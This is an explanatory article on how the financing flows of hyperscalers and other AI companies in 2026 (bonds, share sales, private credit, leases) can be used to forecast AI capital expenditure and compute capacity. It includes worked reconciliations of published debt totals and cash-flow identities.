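# Using corporate financing flows to forecast AI infrastructure spending and compute demand

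## How money raised becomes computing capacity

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centres, which are warehouses full of specialised chips. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a small city. The chips, called accelerators, are designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, and include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Analysts call their capacity "compute" and measure it in chips, calculations per second or gigawatts of power. Compute is expensive. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

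Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last several years, here mostly servers, chips and buildings. Until about 2024, the big technology companies paid for almost all of their capex with cash from their businesses. They now also sell bonds and shares, sign long leases and borrow from investment funds. Much of this becomes public well before a new data centre opens, so corporate financing could help forecast AI infrastructure spending. Money raised pays for capex, which buys chips and buildings. Chips with power and cooling become compute in use, and more compute helps laboratories build more capable AI. Some of the money or its expected effect can be lost at each step.

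### Who builds, who rents and who lends

The largest builders of computing capacity are the hyperscalers, a name that usually covers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 26%, 19% and 16% of the market for rented cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Meta's data centres are comparable in scale, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that they mainly run Meta's own applications.

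Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. AI labs train the leading models and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best known, rent most of their compute, so money invested in a lab often pays for another company's data centre. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI chips, and firms such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture them. The designers have also begun to finance their customers. When Meta sold shares in October 2026, Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Critics call this circular financing, because the customer then buys the supplier's chips.

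A company that needs cash can raise it in several ways. It can sell bonds, which are loans split among many investors, with interest and a repayment date. Bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements. It can sell new shares, which it never has to repay but which divide the company among more owners. Some companies sell shares gradually at the market price, up to a set total, through an at-the-market programme. A company can also lease a building or a rack of chips, paying over years instead of buying it outright. Or it can use private credit, which means loans that investment funds negotiate directly with the borrower and usually hold until repayment. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), think private credit suits data centres because lenders can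 write terms around construction delays and uncertain power supply. By their count, such funds had over $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies at the start of 2026, up from almost nothing a decade earlier.

A single deal often combines several of these. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029, as Fitzgerald notes. In a typical deal of this kind, a special purpose vehicle, a company set up solely for that purpose, owns the asset and owes the debt. The vehicle pays its lenders from the hyperscaler's rent, and most of the borrowing stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

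### From cash to outside money

Lenders came in because the hyperscalers' capex was growing faster than the cash from their operations. Operating cash flow is the cash that a business generates before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting cash capex, the part of capex that a company pays for in cash and does not lease. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, fitted trends to the quarterly accounts of the five hyperscalers from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. If those trends continue, cash capex will overtake operating cash flow, and free cash flow will fall to zero, around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on where the fit begins.

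Reported results have since been close to that. Combined free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter alone it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet and Meta went negative sooner than their trends implied, though Alphabet's quarter included a European Commission fine and a build-up of TPU systems for sale, neither of which is data centre spending.

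Borrowing had already begun to fill the gap. By mid-November 2025 the five companies had issued $121 billion of new debt that year, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, Fortune (2025) reported from Bank of America research. FactSet (2026) compares the yearly increase in the hyperscalers' debt with their capex, and finds that the ratio rose from 9% in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Because a company's cash is interchangeable, we can't tell whether bonds paid for 32% of the servers. Even if new debt did cover 32% of capex, about two thirds would still have come from operating cash, savings and shares.

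Share sales are the newer source of funding. For years, large technology companies bought back their own stock and rarely sold it in bulk. In June 2026 Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale, which FactSet describes as the largest by any listed company. Meta followed in October with a plan to sell up to $97.5 billion in shares.

### Where the chain can break

Money that a company raises may not go to capex. Salesforce, a software firm, sold $25 billion of debt in March 2026 to help pay for share buybacks, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. Nvidia borrowed $20 billion in June, when analysts expected it to spend only $7.95 billion on capex in the whole fiscal year, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026). The hyperscalers' headline totals can also mislead. Of Alphabet's $84.75 billion, $40 billion is an at-the-market programme that mainly covers the tax due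 on employees' share awards. That frees cash Alphabet can invest, but it does not amount to $40 billion of new data centres. Of Meta's $97.5 billion, $60 billion is a ceiling on sales that the company does not expect to begin before 2027.

Forecasts based on fundraising can also miss spending that companies cover with their own cash. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported that Microsoft's capex rose to $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that the company still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. Bond market data alone would have shown little of that spending.

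Equipment prices and delivery times both affect how capex becomes computing capacity. FactSet expects the hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers to roughly double in 2026, to $380 billion, but attributes part of the rise to more expensive components, especially memory, so the number of chips bought would less than double. Microsoft recorded $45.2 billion of capex in a quarter for which it had forecast $50 billion, and blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late. It cut its forecast for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects spending to speed up once the capacity arrives in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. Microsoft's capex figure includes some leases, so a late delivery from a landlord probably shows up as late capex. In such cases spending follows delivery, which makes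 capex less useful as an early signal of capacity.

Many announced data centres will open late or not at all. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate thought as many as half of the projects due that year could slip, and found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts. In October analysts at Bernstein judged only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. Goldman Sachs was less pessimistic, putting the figure at 50% of planned capacity in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. These estimates apply to announced projects, and first-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline. Applying the same discount to a hyperscaler's capex would be a mistake, because capex records money already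 spent or leases that have begun.

The delay between raising money and running new compute varies, so a bond sold this month might pay for chips that arrive in the spring or for compute that starts up in 2028. Satellite and permit data used in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* indicate that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. When Epoch AI examined lead times in 2025, Meta's Hyperion cluster in Louisiana, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, seemed likely to take four to five years.

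Chips that have arrived may still sit idle. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, relays a Business Insider report that Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion every month after that, while some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run them. Some of the racks went into warehouses, and Amazon called it good practice to hold finished hardware close to where it will go. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the report does not show all the incoming systems to be idle. The worldwide gap between chips sold and chips running has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from chip sales of about 20 million "H100-equivalents" (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 GPU) by the end of 2025. Nobody directly observes the delay between sale and use, so the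 estimate depends on the delay assumed. About 16 million were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

The last step, from compute in use to AI capability, is the weakest link, because capex can pay for working chips that are never used for frontier models. Epoch estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select ads and posts.

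### Two readings of a bond sale

If bond sales are an early sign of capex, then when a hyperscaler announces a large bond, a forecaster should raise their estimate of its capex. The reasoning is that companies seldom borrow tens of billions of dollars without a use in mind, and they borrow before they build, so the sale is evidence of construction plans they have not yet made public.

If hyperscalers borrow only to fill the gap between their capex and their operating cash flow, a new bond should not change the forecast. They publish guidance on the year's capex, and analysts publish estimates of their operating cash flow, so the expected borrowing is already known from the difference. Goldman Sachs analysts similarly say that the companies turned to debt and shares, and cut back on buybacks, to fund capex growth that was continuing anyway.

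The same financing event can often be read both as an early sign of spending and as payment for existing commitments. Early in 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion that year to expand its cloud capacity, about half through shares and related securities and the rest through one bond sale. That looks like an early sign, but Oracle already owed tens of billions of dollars in future payments for chips and leases, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*, so it also looks like payment for existing commitments. The sale helps a forecast only if it adds information that guidance and cash-flow estimates lack. It could, because guidance changes. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), and a financing signal that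 came before revisions of that size would be useful.

The timing of a sale complicates both readings. FactSet suggests that hyperscalers sold shares early partly to get ahead of the expected stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would compete for the same investors. A sale date chosen for that reason is weak evidence of when construction will happen.

The link between borrowing and building may differ by borrower. Alphabet can postpone a bond and draw on its cash. A neocloud that relies on credit may be unable to start a site until a lender agrees, so its loans are much more closely tied to the decision to build. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that CoreWeave had ruled out new unsecured debt (borrowing with no asset pledged against it) for the time being, just after its quarterly revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion.

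### Spending, demand and capability

People who forecast AI care about how funding becomes computing capacity because compute is, according to Epoch, the main physical trend behind progress in the leading models, and because finance is one of the few parts of the business with regular public records. Most labs do not publish how many chips they run, but listed companies in the United States have to publish accounts every quarter.

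The link between the labs' growth and the industry's total spending may also tighten. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. While their share is small, they can expand by taking capacity that would have gone to others, even if the total doesn't grow. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch, two labs that start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's stock triples, would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the total, and much of their growth rate would depend on the industry's capex and its financing.

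Financing data might inform a forecast of spending, compute demand or capability, and a good forecast of one can be a poor forecast of another. Spending is the dollars companies lay out. Compute demand is the amount of compute users would buy at a given price, which may be more or less than the amount installed. For example, Meta reportedly planned in July 2026 to sell spare AI capacity to outsiders. FactSet took this to mean that Meta's near-term needs were less than the capacity it was building, even as other companies were short of compute. So Meta's capex overstated its demand, but Epoch had estimated in May that GPU rental prices were up about 30% that year, which suggested unmet demand elsewhere. Capability is what the resulting AI systems can do. It depends on research as well as hardware, so a lab whose compute stopped growing could still train better models on the chips it had.

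## Collecting the financing data and counting each dollar once

Published totals for technology companies' borrowing in 2026 range from $169 billion to $570 billion. They differ because they cover different companies and currencies and stop at different dates, and the largest is a forecast for the full year. A forecaster who switches from one total in June to another in July can mistake a change of definition for a surge in borrowing. A list with one row per deal, checked against the companies' own accounts, is safer.

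### Company accounts

American listed companies file their quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-Q and their annual accounts on Form 10-K, and anyone can download them for free. The accounts include a cash-flow statement, which separates cash from operations, cash spent on investments, and cash from financing. Cash from financing is the money raised by issuing debt and shares, minus repayments, buybacks and dividends. Each figure has a machine-readable tag, so a short program can pull the same line from every company's filing.

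To compare the five hyperscalers, Epoch AI uses the tag `us-gaap:NetCashProvidedByUsedInOperatingActivities` for operating cash flow and `us-gaap:PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment` for cash capex. For Amazon's capex it uses `us-gaap:PaymentsToAcquireProductiveAssets` instead, and a program that looked only for the usual tag could leave Amazon out of the total. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its quarters straddle calendar quarters, and Epoch assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. March to May, for example, counts as the second quarter because two of the three months fall there.

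Epoch leaves out new finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit, because signing one commits a company to future payments but uses little cash at the time. Payment can also come well after delivery. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June lists $29.1 billion of property and equipment that the company had recorded but not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. The cash-flow statement in that filing covers the year to date, so getting second-quarter figures requires subtracting the first quarter's.

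The financing section of the cash flow statement is the best record of money a company has received. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet received about $106 billion: $56.2 billion from debt, $30.5 billion from ordinary shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend. Its operating cash flow was $84.9 billion and its cash capex $80.6 billion, so on paper it could have paid for that capex without new financing. Over the same six months it spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mostly the security firm Wiz, invested $22.1 billion in private companies and added $25.2 billion to its cash. Some of the new money may well pay for data centres later, but a model that matched the whole $106 billion to first-half capex would have been wrong.

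Financing also appears in company accounts with a delay. A bond that Alphabet sold in early April did not show up in its cash-flow statement until the second half of July.

### Prospectuses, databases and bank tallies

Prospectuses are quicker. A company that sells bonds or shares to the public has to publish one, with a line on the "use of proceeds". For most hyperscaler bonds, this line is almost no help. *Meta Platforms $8.5 billion senior notes offering*, a notice from Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on that earlier bond, lists the use as "general corporate purposes", which could include capex or share buybacks. Alphabet uses the same phrase for all $51.8 billion of the notes it issued in the first half of 2026.

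The line is still worth reading because it sometimes gives a specific purpose. Alphabet's June share sale had separate wording for its at-the-market programme, which showed that most of the programme was for tax. The purpose is also clear when a project company, or special purpose vehicle, sells debt. Singh (2025), in *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale*, mentions a $27 billion private bond that paid for Meta's data-centre project in Louisiana, separate from Meta's own bonds that month.

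Commercial databases such as LSEG and Dealogic record individual bond deals, and news reports and research notes often quote their totals. These can be very accurate for public bonds. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026), which draws on Dealogic and company reports, put Alphabet's bonds for the year at $51.9 billion in early June, almost exactly the figure in Alphabet's filing. The $56.2 billion in the cash-flow statement is probably higher because it includes other borrowing, such as drawings on credit lines. It is normal for the cash-flow figure to be higher, but a database total well above it for the same months would mean there was an error in the list of deals.

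Banks and research firms also publish tallies, which are convenient but cause most of the confusion because the companies covered and the definition of AI debt vary from one to the next.

### Choices that change the total

Gross issuance is all the debt and stock a company sold, and net issuance subtracts what it repaid or bought back. Alphabet sold $31.4 billion of debt in the first half of 2025 and repaid $18.4 billion, then sold $56.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and repaid only $5.3 billion. Its gross borrowing rose by 79%, while its net borrowing almost quadrupled, from $13.0 billion to $51.0 billion. Gross figures exaggerated new money in 2025, when Alphabet repaid more than half of what it borrowed, so they understate how fast its reliance on debt has grown. Alphabet also bought back $28.3 billion of stock in the first half of 2025 and none a year later. The net figure is usually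 better for forecasting capex, while the gross figure is more useful for judging how much investors have to absorb.

Bonds in other currencies matter more to the count than they used to. By early June 2026 the hyperscalers had sold $107 billion of bonds in their home market and the equivalent of $62 billion in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, according to figures from the research firm CreditSights reported by GlobalCapital. A tally of dollar bonds alone would have missed more than a third of the total.

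Foreign-currency amounts also need to be converted carefully. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) has a table of hyperscaler bonds by currency under a US dollar heading, but its foreign columns match the local-currency amounts in Alphabet's filing. One entry is 576.5, for a yen bond of ¥576.5 billion that was worth about $3.6 billion at the end of June. Adding up the row as printed would put Alphabet's borrowing at $623 billion. Correct conversions can also differ. Alphabet values its 2026 foreign-currency notes at $31.8 billion in one part of the filing, but the balances at the end of June add up to $30.8 billion, probably because exchange rates had shifted. The exchange rate on the day of the sale is the sensible one to use because it gives roughly the dollar amount the company received.

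Mixing fiscal and calendar years can also cause counting errors. FactSet counts $43 billion of debt for Oracle in its fiscal year to May 2026. That matches the total of an $18 billion bond in September 2025 and a $25 billion bond in early 2026, which a calendar-year tally would put in different years.

Finally, each row should carry a status. Money is *received* when it reaches the company and appears in the cash-flow statement, *committed* when investors or banks have signed a contract to pay later, and *announced* when the company has only described a plan. The distinction matters little for most bonds, which go from announced to received within days, but for share sales in 2026 it made a difference of more than $100 billion.

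### Why the published totals disagree

Two figures for 2025 bond issuance are common. Reuters used LSEG data to count roughly $108 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, as CNA (2026) reported in July. Bank of America (BofA) counted $121 billion of US corporate bonds from those four and Microsoft, according to a March report from CNA (2026).

The Reuters figure is probably larger because it counts bonds in all currencies, though it may instead include one more company. Meta, Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon each sold one very large dollar bond in the autumn of 2025, raising $80.5 billion in total. Alphabet's accounts show another $5 billion in dollars and the equivalent of about $15.6 billion in euros. The sum is about $101 billion, not far below the Reuters figure.

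The dollar bonds total $85.5 billion, well short of BofA's $121 billion. Adding the $27 billion bond for Meta's Louisiana project brings them to $112.5 billion. Both reconstructions then fall $7 billion to $9 billion short, about the size of one medium-sized dollar bond that may be missing from the list. So BofA may have included the project bond and left out the euros, while Reuters did the reverse. Neither has said so, and the match could be a coincidence. If it is right, the two totals differ by $13 billion even though more than $40 billion of deals appear in one but not the other.

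The totals for 2026 are easier to reconcile. CreditSights counted $169 billion in early June: $67.5 billion from Amazon, $51.9 billion from Alphabet and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Reuters counted $194 billion by 7 July, because Amazon had sold another $25 billion bond in between. Including Microsoft as a fifth company doesn't change the totals, because it had sold no bonds.

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), by the head of North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, gives bond totals by company for late November: $63 billion plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies for Amazon, $45 billion plus about $35 billion for Alphabet, and still $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. The total is $229 billion, $35 billion more than in early July. Most of the increase came from Alphabet, which had stepped back from the bond market in June to sell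 shares and then sold about $25 billion of new dollar bonds by late November.

Other mid-year totals were higher because they covered more companies. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) gives $244 billion by 9 July, but its list includes Nvidia and SpaceX. If it counts the four hyperscalers as Reuters does, those two companies account for the extra $50 billion. TrendForce compares its total with $108 billion for 2025, which matches Reuters' figure for the four hyperscalers alone. The comparison is fair only if Nvidia and SpaceX sold no bonds in 2025. Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported a lower total of $225 billion from S&P Global. Since a running total of gross sales can't fall, S&P must have counted a different set of companies or bonds than TrendForce did.

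Morgan Stanley forecasts nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026. Ajmera (2026) reported that the bank had counted nearly $236 billion by 31 May. Subtracting a Canadian-dollar bond that Amazon sold in June from the CreditSights total gives about $159 billion of hyperscaler bonds by that date, which leaves around $77 billion from other borrowers. Part of this is high-yield debt, which borrowers with weaker credit ratings sell at higher interest rates. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) cites $26.6 billion of such bonds for American AI infrastructure in the first four months of the year, more than double the total for all of 2025. Chip companies and project companies probably account for much of the remainder.

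Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expected the five hyperscalers to issue about $250 billion of bonds in 2026. This is the forecast to compare with the $229 billion from Invesco's figures, and it looks about right. BofA forecast $175 billion in March, which the companies had passed by early July. Morgan Stanley's $570 billion would be the better starting point for a forecast that included neoclouds and project companies, but the forecaster would have to remove debt that pays for anything other than infrastructure.

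### The Alphabet and Meta share sales

The headline totals for the two largest share sales of 2026 come to $182 billion. Only about $62 billion of that was cash that the companies could expect within a month of the sale. Alphabet (2026) and Meta (2026) gave the main amounts when they fixed their prices:

| | Alphabet, June 2026 | Meta, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares for the public | $18 billion | $25 billion |
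| Preferred shares that convert into ordinary shares in 2029 | $16.75 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | none |
| At-the-market programme, maximum | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Headline total | $84.75 billion | $97.5 billion |
| Cash soon after the sale | $49.6 billion | about $12.5 billion |

When employees' share awards vest, Alphabet withholds some of the shares and pays the employees' tax in cash. It replaces about the same amount of cash by selling new shares under its at-the-market programme. Alphabet (2026) expected to use about $30 billion of the programme's $40 billion for taxes due in 2026 and did not expect to start selling until the third quarter.

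Free cash flow excludes Alphabet's payments on staff shares because the accounts record them under financing. A forecast that starts from free cash flow should either leave out both these payments and the programme's share sales, or subtract the payments and add the sales. Including only the sales would overstate Alphabet's cash by tens of billions of dollars.

The reported size of Alphabet's offering also changed during the sale. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), from the law firm that represented the company, gives the total as $80 billion at launch, $84.75 billion at pricing and $90 billion after the banks running the sale used their options to buy more shares. Those extra shares are why Alphabet received $49.6 billion, more than the $44.75 billion total of the table's first three rows. Alphabet then spent about $1 billion of the money on contracts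 that limit how much the preferred shares will dilute existing owners.

Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* argued at launch that the number that mattered was $50 billion. Alphabet received very close to that amount in cash, but partly by luck. Morningstar subtracted $30 billion of tax money from the $80 billion but still counted $10 billion of at-the-market sales that had not begun. Investors bought extra shares, which made up the difference.

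Less of Meta's total was cash. The plan was worth $95 billion when it launched on 26 October, and Business Standard reported a day later that it had increased to $97.5 billion. The $60 billion programme cannot start before 2027 because it depends on a new class of share that has not started trading. Meta had signed no agreement for the programme and warned that it might never set one up (Meta, 2026).

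Meta's sale of $25 billion of ordinary shares brought in no cash at first because it used forward sale agreements. In a typical arrangement of this kind, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, and the company delivers new shares and collects the money later. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) reported that Meta expected about $24.9 billion on settlement, which could come as late as 19 November 2027. Only the preferred shares brought in cash at closing, about $12.5 billion, or $14.3 billion if the banks exercised their option in full.

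So the $25 billion belongs in the dataset as committed, with a range of possible dates, and the $60 billion as announced. A forecast of Meta's capex for the last quarter of 2026 should use neither, but the $25 billion is quite relevant to 2027 because investors have already bought the shares at a fixed price.

### Errors and how to spot them

The easiest error to make with bond data is counting refinancing as new money. Alphabet still had $2 billion of notes from 2016 that fall due in 2026, and a new bond that only replaced them would bring in no extra money. Heavy issuance with little change in a company's total debt suggests refinancing, but debt can also change for other reasons. Alphabet took on $1.2 billion of debt when it bought the energy developer Intersect, and the dollar value of its 2025 euro notes fell by $0.5 billion in six months without any repayment. Definitions of debt vary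 too. Brill puts the rise in hyperscalers' debt since the end of 2024 at $365 billion, but their bond sales over that time come to only $337 billion to $350 billion before repayments. His measure probably includes loans or leases. It is best to compare issuance with the repayments line in the cash-flow statement before turning to the balance sheet.

If a dataset counts the maximum a company plans to raise as cash, it will show a large announcement with no matching receipt in the company's accounts a quarter or two later. Oracle planned to raise up to $50 billion in 2026. By early June it had sold $25 billion of ordinary bonds and $5 billion of convertible securities, but had yet to raise the last $20 billion, in shares. Bond sales can end up larger than first reported. News reports in October 2025 said Meta was selling at least $25 billion of bonds, and the final amount was $30 billion. A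 dataset built from launch-day news will therefore tend to overstate share programmes and understate bonds. It may also count the same sale several times when headlines give different totals, as they did for Alphabet's raise ($80 billion, $84.75 billion and $90 billion).

Financing plans can overlap even at one company. FactSet reports that Oracle intends to raise about $40 billion in the fiscal year from June 2026 to May 2027, roughly half of it as debt. The other half is probably the $20 billion of shares left over from its 2026 plan, so adding the two plans gives $90 billion when the total is more likely $70 billion.

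Double counting is harder to notice when the same deal is listed at two companies, because each company's record is correct. It can happen when one company's investment is another company's funding. For example, a list that included both Nvidia's June bond and Meta's share sale could count Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta's shares twice. The $22.1 billion that Alphabet put into private companies is a larger case. If some of them are AI companies that announced the money as a funding round, it would appear in both their totals and Alphabet's borrowing.

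Leases can also cause double counting. The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026) mentions that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and lease them to SpaceX, for about $40 billion in total principal payments. Adding the affiliate's borrowing to SpaceX's lease would count the same chips twice.

An analyst can avoid double counting in an industry total by counting each dollar at the company that sold bonds or shares to ordinary investors to raise it, and marking later transfers as internal. A forecast of one company's spending instead requires assigning each dollar to the company that will buy the equipment. A dataset works for both if each row records who supplied the money and who received it.

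## Estimating capital spending from cash flow and new funding

A list of deals records the money that came in. To get from there to capex, a forecaster also has to account for the cash the company earned and for everything else it paid for. Every dollar that enters a company either leaves again or stays in the bank, so anyone who knows the other flows can find capex by subtraction:

> Capex = operating cash flow + net new debt + net new share capital − buybacks and dividends − acquisitions and other investments − increase in cash

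This is an accounting identity, so it holds for every company in every quarter, whatever the reason for the spending. It can't show that issuing a bond caused a company to build a data centre. It is useful because a forecaster who applies it has to account for every dollar, including those not spent on data centres.

### What each term contains

Operating cash flow is normally the largest term. It starts from profit and adds back costs that used no cash. In Alphabet's third quarter of 2026, these included $8.4 billion of depreciation, the gradual writing-down of equipment the company already owned, and $8.6 billion of pay in shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Operating cash flow also depends on working capital, which covers inventory, customers' unpaid bills and the company's own unpaid bills. A company that builds up inventory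 has less cash than its profit suggests.

Net new debt is after repayments, and net new share capital is after the tax on staff share awards. Acquisitions and other investments include stakes in AI labs. The last term, the change in savings, is subtracted because money added to savings has not been spent, and a company that draws down its savings can spend more than it takes in. Savings should include short-term securities, since large companies keep most of their spare money in them.

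The identity uses cash capex. A forecaster who wants to include finance leases has to add the amount financed by the leases both to capex and to the funding on the right-hand side.

Microsoft's quarter to September 2026 is a simple case because the company sold no bonds. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a sceptical market commentary, lists operating cash flow of $58.0 billion, debt repayments of $4.85 billion, "other" investments of $12.9 billion and a $12.3 billion fall in cash and short-term investments. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gives $10.2 billion for dividends and buybacks. Subtracting the repayments, "other" investments, dividends and buybacks from operating cash flow, then adding the fall in cash and short-term investments, gives capex of about $42.4 billion. Actual capex was $39.4 billion. The $3 billion difference is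 probably a few smaller items, such as acquisitions and tax on staff shares. Microsoft's cash and short-term investments fell because its free cash flow of $18.6 billion didn't cover its other outflows.

A forecaster who skipped the later terms would have overestimated Alphabet's capex in the same quarter by more than 60%. Alphabet had $42.3 billion of operating cash flow and raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from shares, a total of $83.4 billion, but its capex was $51.4 billion. The share proceeds probably covered the tax on staff share awards. Most of the note proceeds went to neither capex nor buybacks, since capex exceeded operating cash flow by only $9.1 billion and Alphabet bought back no stock.

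### Where the borrowed money goes in 2026

In July, Goldman Sachs forecast that the five hyperscalers would together spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026, generate about $778 billion in operating cash flow and sell about $250 billion of bonds, according to CNA. Operating cash flow alone would cover capex and leave about $28 billion. With the bond sales, the companies would have about $278 billion for other purposes, before counting any share sales.

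Some of that money is easy to find. Alphabet's acquisitions, investments in private companies and increase in cash totaled $81 billion in the first half of the year. Microsoft's payments to shareholders, debt repayments and other investments totaled $28 billion in one quarter, or more than $110 billion a year at that rate, although Microsoft funds them with its own cash, not bonds.

Adding the companies together hides another reason to borrow, because Microsoft's spare cash can't pay for Amazon's servers. If one company has $50 billion left over and another is $50 billion short, the group's free cash flow is zero, but the second company still has to sell $50 billion of bonds. A forecast of borrowing should add up each company's shortfall and ignore the surpluses.

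Companies also borrow before they need the money, and an annual total can't show this. The proceeds of a bond issued in spring may stay in the bank until autumn, when capex is higher. Alphabet's first-half cash build-up looks like an example, since its free cash flow was negative in the second and third quarters.

Goldman's $28 billion margin would disappear if operating cash flow came in 4% below forecast. Its $750 billion capex figure also looks low for five companies. By Fitzgerald's count, October guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone adds up to $720–740 billion, which would leave implausibly little for Oracle. The two figures may be compatible if Goldman counted only cash spending, because Microsoft's guidance includes finance leases.

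### Epoch AI's crossover date

A forecaster can estimate when the hyperscalers will depend on outside money by extending the trends in their operating cash flow and capex. Epoch AI did this in June 2026, fitting a constant growth rate to each series from just after the release of GPT-4. It found that operating cash flow was growing 23% a year and cash capex 70%, so capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

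With those growth rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by about 8% every quarter, so an 8% error in either fitted line moves the crossover by one quarter. This makes the date sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When Epoch started the cash-flow fit at different points between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, the crossover ranged from roughly the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter, because operating cash flow is uneven through the year. Amazon, for example, collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter.

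Epoch also estimated when each company's capex would exceed its operating cash flow. Oracle's already did, and Amazon's was starting to at about the time of publication. Alphabet would follow around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

Epoch describes these as simple extrapolations, and they leave out any link between the two lines, even though AI capex affects future operating cash flow. Capex can raise cash flow if customers rent the new capacity, or lower it for a while if the company ties up money in inventory and bills its customers haven't yet paid.

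### The third-quarter results

The companies reported results for the forecast quarter in late October. The free cash flow figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed by Finance.ua, and most of the others come from the companies' own releases. Amazon's operating cash flow here is the sum of its capex and free cash flow.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow | Crossover on Epoch's trend |
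|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.3 | 75.8 | −33.5 | About Q2 2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 | Q3 2028 |
| Four companies | 175.4 | 201.5 | −26.1 | |

Combined capex at these four companies overtook operating cash flow when Epoch's trend projected it would. But capex was already $26 billion, or 15%, above operating cash flow, a level the trend would reach a quarter or two after the crossover. Including Oracle, as Epoch does, would make the shortfall larger.

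Capex and operating cash flow had both moved away from their trends. A year earlier, the four companies had cash capex of about $98 billion and operating cash flow of about $160 billion. Capex had since roughly doubled, compared with trend growth of 70%, and operating cash flow had grown by about 10%, compared with trend growth of 23%.

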